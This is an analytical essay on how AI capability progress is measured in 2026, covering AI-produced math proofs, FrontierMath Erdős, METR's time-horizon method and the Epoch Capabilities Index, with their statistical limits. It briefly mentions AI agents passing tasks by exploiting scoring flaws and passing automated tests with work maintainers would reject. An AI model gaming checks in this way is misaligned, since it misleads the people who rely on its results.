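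Almost no one understood the proof at the time. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help and called its main construction "alien craziness". People seem to have contributed little to finding the proofs in this release. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

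The same release included a proof that L = BPL. This means that if a computer can solve a problem with very little memory and random coin flips, it can also solve it with about as little memory and no randomness. Aaronson says the truth of L = BPL was never in serious doubt. He links to a Lean certificate for Unique Games, but only to a written paper for L = BPL.

Written proofs are easier to get wrong than proofs checked in Lean. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, then withdrew three the next day because of a sign error and patched another 14, according to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026). Lean's checks would catch that kind of error. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the results without a Lean version "could have issues".

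### Confirming a result does not measure its size

A checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that Alpöge and Claude together did something that no mathematician had managed in 167 years. Human experts' judgment doesn't limit that finding, so the third cause of a ceiling, a grader who can't recognize better work, doesn't apply. Epoch AI calls an earlier AI result of this kind an "existence proof" that AI can contribute to research mathematics.

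One correct proof does not show how far the system is beyond the experts when the problem's difficulty is unknown. The proof could have come from a moderately able system if the problem was easy, or from a very able one if it was hard.

The number of years a problem has been open is a poor guide to its difficulty. The oldest conjecture in *FrontierMath Erdős* dates from 1931. GPT-6 Astra disproved it in two of four attempts, once for $405, while no attempt solved 63 of the other problems. Some problems stay open because they are hard and others because few people have looked at them. Bloom notes that many of the Erdős problems that AI solved earlier were obscure and needed only simple changes to well-known techniques.

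Proof length is no better a measure. Five days after Alpöge's release, a group at Anthropic posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which Quanta Magazine (2026) describes as the first historically significant proof from an AI model. The written proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the paper could cite, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

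Using unsolved problems also biases the comparison against people. A collection of unsolved problems includes only those that people have failed to solve, so the human score starts at zero. Humanity's Last Exam similarly filtered out questions that AI models could answer. An AI system no better than a good mathematician, but with different blind spots, would solve some of the unsolved problems. Such a system is much less likely to solve the Riemann hypothesis, which generations of the best mathematicians have attempted, than a conjecture that two people tried a few times.

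Even for famous problems, human experts may have been close to a solution. In September 2026, three weeks before OpenAI's release, Dor Minzer of MIT and two doctoral students posted a proof of a weaker statement related to the Unique Games Conjecture. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that they hurried to post it because of rumours about the AI proof. Nobody knows whether people would have needed two more years or fifty to prove the full conjecture.

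### Missing failures and undisclosed costs

Adamczewski and Bloom call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator", because developers announce successes but seldom failures. Suppose two companies each announce ten solved problems of equal difficulty, but one tried 20 problems and the other tried 1,000. Their announcements look the same, but their success rates are 50% and 1%, which puts their systems 4.6 units of ability apart in the logistic model.

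OpenAI's counts of solved problems can be misleading without the number of problems attempted. The company announced one major result in May 2026 and ten in August. By 21 September, its newest internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. Aaronson counted 372 results in the October release. The models' ability surely grew over this period, but the counts alone don't show how much. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) describes the August results as a selection, and the later totals depend on how many problems the company tried. If a model solves a fixed share of the problems it attempts, trying four times as many will produce four times as many results without any improvement in the model.

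Disclosure has improved a little. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the company has published statistics on how many problems it attempted in the October release. The average result used about as much compute as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. This figure covers only the compute used per successful answer, but calculating the ability increment requires the effective compute used to train the model.

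Outsiders also can't repeat the experiment because the model is not public. AGMAI, an independent group of mathematicians that advises AI companies, asks the companies in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. Epoch AI built Open Problems partly to supply a denominator for success rates, but it stopped displaying failed attempts on its website in June 2026.

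### Whether the results give a rate of progress

The famous proofs do not give a rate, because each is a single success at an unknown difficulty and cost. *FrontierMath Erdős* comes much closer to giving one, because it gives every model the same problems and budget and counts the failures.

Its first results are still too sparse to compare models. Four of the five models scored zero, so their scores are no more useful for ranking them than scores on a saturated test. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of 68 problems, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 10% and is too few to show that it is better than the other four. The result also depends heavily on spending. GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures in the benchmark run, which cost roughly $20,000, and five across all of Epoch AI's attempts, which cost over $220,000 in total. A developer could therefore report rising totals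 with an unchanged model by spending more each year.

By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved, many of them by OpenAI's October release. This count includes every solution by anyone, at any cost and with any amount of human help, so it is not a single model's score. A single model that went from two solved conjectures to 17 under the test's own rules would have gained about 2.4 units of ability in the logistic model.

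Future models could solve enough of the remaining problems to show a meaningful trend, until the solutions leak into their training data. Epoch AI plans to correct for leaks by comparing models only on problems that were still unsolved at the models' training cutoffs. As models solve the easier problems, the remaining set will become smaller and harder, so later scores could fall even while ability rises. Estimating ability from these scores would require an estimate of each problem's difficulty, and for most of the problems the only evidence of difficulty so far is that nobody has solved them.

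## METR's time horizon: difficulty measured in human working time

It is hard to know how difficult a problem is before someone solves it, and often it is still unclear afterward. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, therefore uses tasks that people can already do and measures how long they take. Its time horizon for an AI system is the length, in human working time, of the tasks that the system completes with a given probability, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure and reported a horizon of around 50 minutes for leading models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

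A percentage score can't exceed 100%, but a time horizon can grow from minutes to hours, weeks or years, so in principle it could keep rising long after an exam had stopped measuring progress. In practice, METR needs tasks of the right length and a credible estimate of how long each one takes a human, and in 2026 it began to run out of both.

### How METR calculates a horizon

The January 2026 version of METR's test suite has 228 tasks, which take people from a second to about 30 hours. Most are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each comes with clear instructions and a program that scores the result.

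METR first measures how long each task takes people. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals with about five years of experience on average and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI systems. People typically make about four attempts at each task. METR excludes failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the remaining times, so if two people finish in two hours and eight hours, the task counts as four hours long. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

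These professionals are new to each project, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a freelancer or a new hire. Someone who already knew the code would be faster.

The AI system then attempts every task, usually six or eight times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR checks for passes that exploited a flaw in the scoring. The time the system takes doesn't affect the result, although its successful attempts are typically several times faster than a person's.

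Finally, METR fits a curve to the system's results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Here p is the chance of success on a task and t is the task's human time. METR chooses the values of h and β that best fit the passes and fails. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. β controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. This is the logistic curve that test designers use, with β log h as the system's ability and β log t as the task's difficulty. By using it, METR assumes that doubling a task's human time always adds the same amount of difficulty.

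Setting p to 80% and solving for t gives the 80% horizon:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If h is 12 hours and β is 0.7, then (1/4)^(1/0.7) is about 0.14, and the 80% horizon is about 1.7 hours. The same curve gives these chances of success:

| Human time of the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 97% |
| 1 hour | 85% |
| 1.7 hours | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 38% |
| 87 hours | 20% |

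The success rate declines gradually as tasks get longer. A system with a 12-hour horizon would fail about one in seven one-hour tasks and complete more than a third of 24-hour tasks.

The 50% success rate also averages over tasks that suit the system and tasks that don't. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

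People often misread a two-hour horizon as meaning that a system can work unsupervised for two hours. A collection of short tasks does not count as a long task. METR counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could do them in parallel.

### The suite runs out of long tasks

METR (2026) increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in the January version of the suite. It had measured human times for only five of these and used estimates for the rest. Even at its release, the new suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do.

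METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart in February. In early March it corrected a mistake in its analysis, and the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The corrected estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, counts 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that should take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Cotra, who works at METR, calls the benchmark "nearly saturated".

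The upper end of the interval is so high because METR needs tasks that a model fails to set an upper bound on its ability, as the newsletter Understanding AI explains. Suppose a suite has five 30-hour tasks. If β is 0.7, a model with a 12-hour horizon should solve about 1.7 of them, and one with a 66-hour horizon about 3.2. A difference of one or two tasks could easily be due to luck. METR's David Rein warned that the measurement was "extremely noisy".

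Exam scores flatten at the ceiling, but an estimated time horizon can keep rising while the interval around it widens until the estimate is of little use. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite it used. The Mythos Preview model was the last on that version of the chart.

In January, Cotra's median guess for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours. By early March, it was over 100 hours, and Cotra doubted that METR's team could create tasks long enough to measure a horizon that long.

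### How much the estimates depend on the analysis

METR's Alexander Barry (2026), in *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results*, recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 under other reasonable assumptions. Most of them lowered it:

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Counting every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a pass | about 9 h |
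| Correcting for noise in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Using only the private tasks | 7 h 11 min |
| Using only the private tasks and correcting for noise | 5 h 20 min |

Giving Opus 4.6 a perfect record on the short tasks lowers its 50% horizon by a quarter but almost doubles its 80% horizon, to over two hours. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and the logistic curve can only fit these failures by sloping more gently. A gentler slope also implies more success on very long tasks, where the suite has too little data to correct the curve. Removing the trivial failures makes the curve steeper. Barry also tried about ten other ways of fitting the curve, and reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon.

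About 15% of the tasks are public. Leaving them out cuts the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 40%, almost entirely because of a few machine learning research tasks on which the model did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. Barry suspects the drop just shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

The human times are also noisy. Barry estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of METR's estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest listed times probably include many that METR has overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models. To estimate this effect, Barry added extra noise to the human times, measured how far the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This reduced the horizon by 36%, but Barry is very uncertain about the size of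 the correction and can't rule out zero.

However, METR also ignores failed human attempts, which makes tasks look shorter than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post by ErnestScribbler (2026), finds that accounting for these failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

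The growth rate is much more stable. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's variations. This is mostly arithmetic. If every task really takes people half as long as METR thinks, horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours become 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 hours, which still double at the same rate. An error changes the doubling time only if it grows or shrinks with the length of the task. METR may have introduced such an error by assigning stronger professionals to the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler notes that the public data can't rule this out.

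The choice of tasks and of starting year matters more. METR published doubling times for both its old suite of 170 tasks and the new one:

| Models released | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not retest the oldest models, so the first row uses their old results in both columns. A doubling time of 196 days multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 a year, and one of 89 days by about 17. Over two years, the slowest trend would multiply it by 13 and the fastest by nearly 300, although all of these figures come from the same organization using the same method.

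### The update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original, as well as more open-ended tasks. If these estimates are about as accurate as METR's earlier ones, a task listed at 40 hours could easily take a typical professional from 10 to 160 hours.

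The exponential trend had continued. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months and that models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a work week. That horizon is longer than Cotra's January guess for the end of the year but shorter than the revised one.

The doubling time gives a rough estimate of the ability increment. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute also grows about tenfold a year, so each order of magnitude of effective compute would multiply the horizon by about ten. With β at 0.7, that is a gain of about 1.6 units of ability in the logistic model. With the original paper's seven-month doubling time, the horizon would grow only 3.3-fold per order of magnitude, a gain of about 0.8 units.

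METR also added tasks that require judgment, and models did much worse on them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. Computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models struggle with open-ended tasks.

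A likely explanation is that developers train models heavily with reinforcement learning, which works best when a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as when a scientist chooses a new research direction. METR's standard tasks all have automatic scoring, so they come from the kind of work in which models have improved fastest. Even within software, automatic tests can overstate the quality of the work. METR's *Notes* cite a March 2026 finding that project maintainers would reject roughly half of recent AI agents' solutions that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

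Judgment tasks have no obvious longest item, so they could stay useful longer than the rest of the suite. But METR's researchers might not notice if a model designed a better evaluation than any they could produce.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a related objection based on data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Naam estimates METR horizons for recent models by extrapolating from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. At 80% success, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

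The size of the gap is unsurprising, since METR already warns that its tasks are "cleaner" than real work and expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work. Naam is also comparing the companies' data with extrapolations, which may be wrong even if METR's measurements are right. The growth rate is a bigger problem because METR has found similar exponential trends in other domains, yet by Naam's account OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. If that continues, the doubling time on METR's suite will be a poor guide to how fast AI is getting better at research.

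### A doubling is not always the same step

METR's formula treats a move from 3 to 30 minutes as equal to a move from 30 minutes to 5 hours, since both multiply the human time by ten. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this assumption in October 2026 with METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from which systems solved it, then related that difficulty to human time with a spline, a curve that can bend to fit the data.

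The spline is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which means that for AI systems, a task that takes a person half an hour is hardly more difficult than one that takes a few minutes. Outside this range, difficulty rises roughly in line with the logarithm of human time, as METR assumes. A system whose time horizon goes from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The spline was also better than METR's approach at predicting results on tasks that were not used to fit it, on all 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian used.

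This changes the estimates mainly for models of the GPT-4 era, whose horizons were between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the different curves nearly coincide. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth.

Their method also gives each system an ability score whose units don't involve human time. After rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than the horizons from the spline do. So METR's chart tracks ability on its suite well, even where its labels in minutes and hours are somewhat off. This helps in estimating the ability increment. Lewis's objection that the logistic curve is only one of several that fit the data still applies, because the ability scores depend on that curve too.

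There is no reason to expect the straight line to continue for horizons beyond a day. Week-long tasks might be barely harder for AI than day-long ones, so that horizons would rise quickly with little improvement in ability. They might also be much harder, and then horizons would stall while ability kept growing. Nguyen and Fithian's method could detect either pattern, but only after someone has built enough long tasks and tested many systems on them.

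In some fields, human time is a bad measure of difficulty for tasks of any length. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that it barely predicts AI success in understanding videos, and a 2026 study that found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles and finds that it ranks models sensibly. Using a quite different formula for how success declines with human time gives similar rankings and horizons of the same order of magnitude. But the paper recommends reading the horizons only as summaries of results on one benchmark, since they depend on the choice of people and tasks.

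### Chess programs with a horizon of years

Chess shows how strange horizons can become when a system is much better than the people who provide the times. Suppose someone in the late 1990s had measured chess programs against a good club player who gains 50 rating points with each doubling of thinking time. The task is to play as well as this player does with t minutes per move, and a program's horizon is the t at which the two are evenly matched.

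If a program is 500 points stronger than the player at three minutes per move, its lead equals ten doublings of the player's thinking time, so its horizon is 51 hours per move. The best programs of the time led a good club player by at least that much. A program with a lead of 1,000 points would have a horizon of about six years per move. These numbers would have been absurd as a forecast of what computers were about to do, since a program with a 51-hour horizon in chess could not do an hour of a secretary's work.

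METR's definition partly answers this objection, because a horizon applies only to the tasks in the suite. METR rejects the idea that a system with a two-hour horizon can do all intellectual work that takes a person two hours. Its suite is also much more varied than chess, though it is mostly software work. The trend in the chess example would also have been informative, since each doubling of the horizon corresponds to a real gain of 50 points.

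But the example doesn't hold at high ratings, because no player keeps gaining 50 points per doubling forever, and eventually another year of thought doesn't help. A program that plays better than the club player ever could has no finite horizon, and later improvements leave its horizon unchanged. The rating at which this happens depends on the player chosen. Against a world champion, the same program might have a horizon of a few minutes.

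METR's times also come from competent professionals, not from the best in the world. If the best expert is four times as fast, a 40-hour horizon in the professionals' working time is a 10-hour horizon in that expert's. No point on the scale marks human level. People can finish every task with a measured time, so a long horizon does not by itself show that a system can do anything people can't.

### Tasks that no person has finished

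Timing people soon becomes impractical as tasks get longer. Four attempts at one month-long task would take about 640 hours of expert work, and a useful suite would need dozens of such tasks. Many of the attempts would also fail, and METR's method uses only the successful ones.

Cotra suspects that the time horizon starts to become less meaningful for tasks of several weeks. One person can fix a failing test in an hour, but five people can't do it in 12 minutes, because each step depends on the one before. A team can divide up a month-long software project, though, and will usually finish it sooner than one person would. Cotra compares most projects that would take one person many months to a school test of 100 questions, which is 100 short tasks.

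If that is right, a system that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might be able to complete projects of any size, with some copies assigning the work and others doing it. Its horizon would jump from weeks to years without any improvement in the underlying model. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. It might still work for a surprisingly large share of software projects. However, such a project would not count as a long task under METR's rule against adding up short tasks.

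One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. This would account for projects that people can divide among themselves and extend the scale to work that no individual could finish in a lifetime. Measuring that time would still require a team to finish the project, or someone to guess how long it would take.

Some tasks are impossible for people no matter how long they work, so these tasks have no value of t to put in the formula. In Manheim's example of a system that finds cancers nobody can see on a scan, a radiologist who looked for a year would do no better than one who looked for an hour. METR could leave such tasks out, but the suite would then exclude the work on which a system is furthest ahead of people.

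An unsolved problem is a less extreme case, because people might eventually solve it. In 2025, an expert could have given almost any estimate of how many hours of human work the Riemann hypothesis still required. The 167 years between the conjecture and its proof don't help with the estimate, because they measure calendar time rather than working time. If METR added the problem to its suite and credited Claude with solving it, the effect on Claude's horizon would depend on the expert's guess.

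## The Epoch Capabilities Index: many tests joined on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale of ability, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It estimates how hard each benchmark is from AI systems' scores, so unlike METR's ranking of tasks, it doesn't need data on how long tasks take people.

Epoch AI built the index because benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so no single benchmark covers a long period of progress. GPT-2 and many much better models would score zero on FrontierMath. All recent models would score almost perfectly on WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019. The method for joining such tests comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which also funded it.

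### Estimating ability and difficulty together

The formula is the logistic curve again, this time applied to a whole benchmark instead of a single question or task:

score = σ(α(C − D))

σ is the same function as in METR's formula, C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The slope controls how fast scores rise with ability. It is steep if the benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, and shallow if they range from easy to very hard.

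Nobody knows these values in advance. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that models count as more capable if they do well on difficult benchmarks, and benchmarks count as more difficult if capable models do badly on them. Although these definitions depend on each other, a computer can search for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They did not use release dates, training compute or anyone's opinion of how hard a benchmark is.

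Here is an invented example with three models and two tests, both with a slope of 1:

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | not taken | 0 |
| Q | 95% | 27% | 3 |
| R | not taken | 73% | 5 |

Let the easy test's difficulty be 0. P scores 50% on it, so P's ability is also 0. Q scores 95% on the easy test, which puts Q's ability at 3, and 27% on the hard test, which puts that test's difficulty one unit above Q's ability, at 4. R scores 73% on the hard test, so R's ability is one unit above the test's difficulty, at 5. R is therefore five units more able than P, although they never took the same test. The formula also predicts that P would score about 2% on the hard test and R about 99% on the easy one.

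The comparison between P and R depends entirely on Q. If some of the hard test's answers had leaked into Q's training data and raised its score on that test to 50%, the test would seem one unit easier and R one unit less able. Real data contain many models that link tests as Q does, and Ho and colleagues kept only models with scores on at least four benchmarks.

The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

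A single number per model predicts scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explains 81% of the variation on average. Some errors follow a pattern. Claude models do better than predicted on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a picture was taken.

Ho and colleagues also checked whether developers were inflating the results by optimizing for well-known tests. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks that developers report than on those they don't. This gap equals a few months of progress at most, and random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps of similar size.

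### The record up to late 2026

| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 137 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 (fixed) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154 |
| GPT-6 Astra | autumn 2026 | 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The newest scores are above the 14-point trend, which would have reached about 167 by November 2026 if extended from o1-mini's score. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 set a record of 174. They note that AI's contributions to AI research could be speeding up progress, but that the record is just one data point.

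Scores can change after publication because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index when new results arrive. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 when it first took the lead, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. By November its score was 169, though the model had not changed. At 14 points a year, those three points equal about 11 weeks of progress. Epoch AI had switched to a new statistical method in the meantime, but this moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

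The new method is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible abilities for each model and the probability that one model is better than another. For example, Bogaart and colleagues estimate a 72% chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

Which model counts as "more capable" here depends on the choice of benchmarks. Epoch AI also calculates scores from the benchmarks in a single domain. On mathematics alone, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a record 170. On software engineering alone, it gets 164 and Fable 5.1 gets 167, which reverses their order. Scores also depend on how questions are grouped into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, although the questions and answers would be the same.

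### What happens at the top of the scale

Combining benchmarks lets us keep measuring progress after any one of them saturates, as long as harder ones are available. But each test is still most sensitive near its own difficulty. The LessWrong post *A benchmark is a sensor* points out that spreading questions across a wider range of difficulty leaves few at each level.

Two benchmarks in Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrate this. ARC-AGI, the test of abstract reasoning, and WeirdML, a test of machine learning on unusual problems, have the same difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI's slope is 0.21 and WeirdML's is 0.08, so the formula gives these expected scores:

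| ECI | ARC-AGI | WeirdML |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 25% | 39% |
| 150 | 72% | 59% |
| 169 | 99.3% | 87% |
| 174 | 99.8% | 91% |

The five-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 corresponds to half a percentage point on ARC-AGI and four percentage points on WeirdML. On a test of 200 questions, that would be one or eight extra correct answers, respectively. The scores of the best models therefore depend mostly on the few benchmarks that are very hard or have a shallow slope.

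Near the ceiling, small errors in a score become large errors in estimated ability. With 200 questions and a slope of 1, the range of one standard error on either side of a score covers about 0.65 units of ability at 95% and about 1.75 units at 99%. If Q had scored 99% on the easy test in the example above, R's lead over P would have been less certain, because the calculation depends on Q's score.

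The uncertainty is also lopsided. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with an interval extending 2.5 points below and 4.4 points above. As with METR's horizons, there were probably too few hard tests to rule out a much higher ability.

Errors in answer keys cause a different problem, because the formula assumes that a sufficiently able model would score 100%. Suppose such errors limited every model to 98% on ARC-AGI, a score that corresponds to an ECI of 164 under the formula. Models above 164 would still score 98%, so the benchmark would pull the estimate for Fable 5.2 down a little toward 164.

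The logistic curve never quite reaches 100%, so a higher ability always fits a perfect score better than a lower one. Epoch AI therefore changes scores of 100% to 99.9% before the calculation. Taken by itself, a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI corresponds to an ECI of 178, while a score of 99% corresponds to 167. The other benchmarks and the allowance for noise make the real effect of choosing 99.9% over 99% much smaller, but *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) finds that the choice does affect the index.

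The ECI formula has no maximum, as Epoch AI states, but the index can't measure ability beyond what its hardest benchmark tests. If a model got full marks on every test, its score would depend on the rule for perfect scores, and a model twice as good would get the same score. Epoch AI wouldn't publish a score for either model, because it requires at least four results between 10% and 90%.

The index had not reached that point by late 2026. If the formula is right, there is a 99% probability that GPT-6 Astra is better than Fable 5.1, whose score is only a few points lower, so enough hard benchmarks were left to tell the two models apart.

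New benchmarks can extend the scale, but their difficulty is uncertain at first. If almost every model scores near zero on a benchmark, it is hard to tell whether the benchmark is slightly too hard for them or far too hard. Ho and colleagues think this causes their method to somewhat overestimate the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks. Results from better models can correct these estimates, and the corrections can also shift models' scores on the scale.

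The index is also limited by what the people who write its benchmarks can do. Some kinds of test might measure beyond that point, but the index can't use all of them because each benchmark needs a score between 0 and 1. Epoch AI therefore leaves out tests that rate models by their wins against each other.

A developer with difficult tests of its own can build a longer scale. Anthropic has an internal version of the index, the AECI. According to a page of notes titled *Epoch AI*, it covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. A companion page, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, traces the AECI to the company's evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview. Few models have results on both the public and the internal benchmarks, so the link between the two sets is weak. AECI scores are therefore not comparable with Epoch AI's, and outsiders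 can't check them because they haven't seen the internal tests.

### When a point means the same amount everywhere

Epoch AI describes the index as linear, so going from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as going from 140 to 150. In the formula, a ten-point gain multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark (the ratio of right answers to wrong ones) by the same factor at every level. The factor is about 8 on ARC-AGI and about 2 on WeirdML.

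This holds only if the logistic curve is the right one for every benchmark, so Lewis's objection applies here too. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. It explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, against 86.4% for the logistic curve, and the two did about equally well at predicting scores left out of the calculation. But the two methods space the models differently. If three models score 50%, 73% and 88% on a test, the logistic curve puts them at equal distances. With the straight line, the first gap is about one and a half times the second.

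The scale can be stretched much further without changing the order of the models. When the index launched, a gain of five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, a model that went from 130 to 150 and then to 170 would multiply its time horizon by 16 each time, perhaps from one hour to 16 and then to 256. The two gains are equal in ECI points, but the second is 16 times as large in hours, and the benchmark scores can't determine which spacing is right.

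Some comparisons don't depend on the spacing of scores on the index. If one developer takes a year to go from 140 to 150 and another takes six months, the second is twice as fast over that range, however anyone rescales the index. Claims that progress has sped up are less secure because they compare different parts of the scale. Epoch AI finds that the best score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. Stretching the scale smoothly would turn a straight line into a gradual curve, so it doesn't explain a sudden break well.

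A change in the mix of benchmarks is a better explanation for the index's faster rise. More than half of the benchmarks in Ho and colleagues' data date from 2024 or later, and they say the set is probably biased toward areas such as mathematics and reasoning. If the newer tests focus on what reasoning models do best, the index would have started to rise faster even if broader ability had not. Epoch AI points out that METR's time horizon also sped up in 2024, but METR's automatically scored software tasks may favour the same models.

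Ho and colleagues also built a method for detecting accelerations and tested it on simulated data. It falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none. In the real data it found a 1.95-fold acceleration, just short of the twofold threshold they had set.

With these caveats, the index gives a figure for the ability increment. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the index's rise of 14 points a year equals 14 points per tenfold increase in effective compute. Ho and colleagues' data allow a more direct estimate from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, the models shared algorithms and data but differed in training compute. On average, ten times the compute added about 0.39 units on the paper's scale, or roughly 10 points on the public one. The gain varied by generation from about 7 to 13 points.

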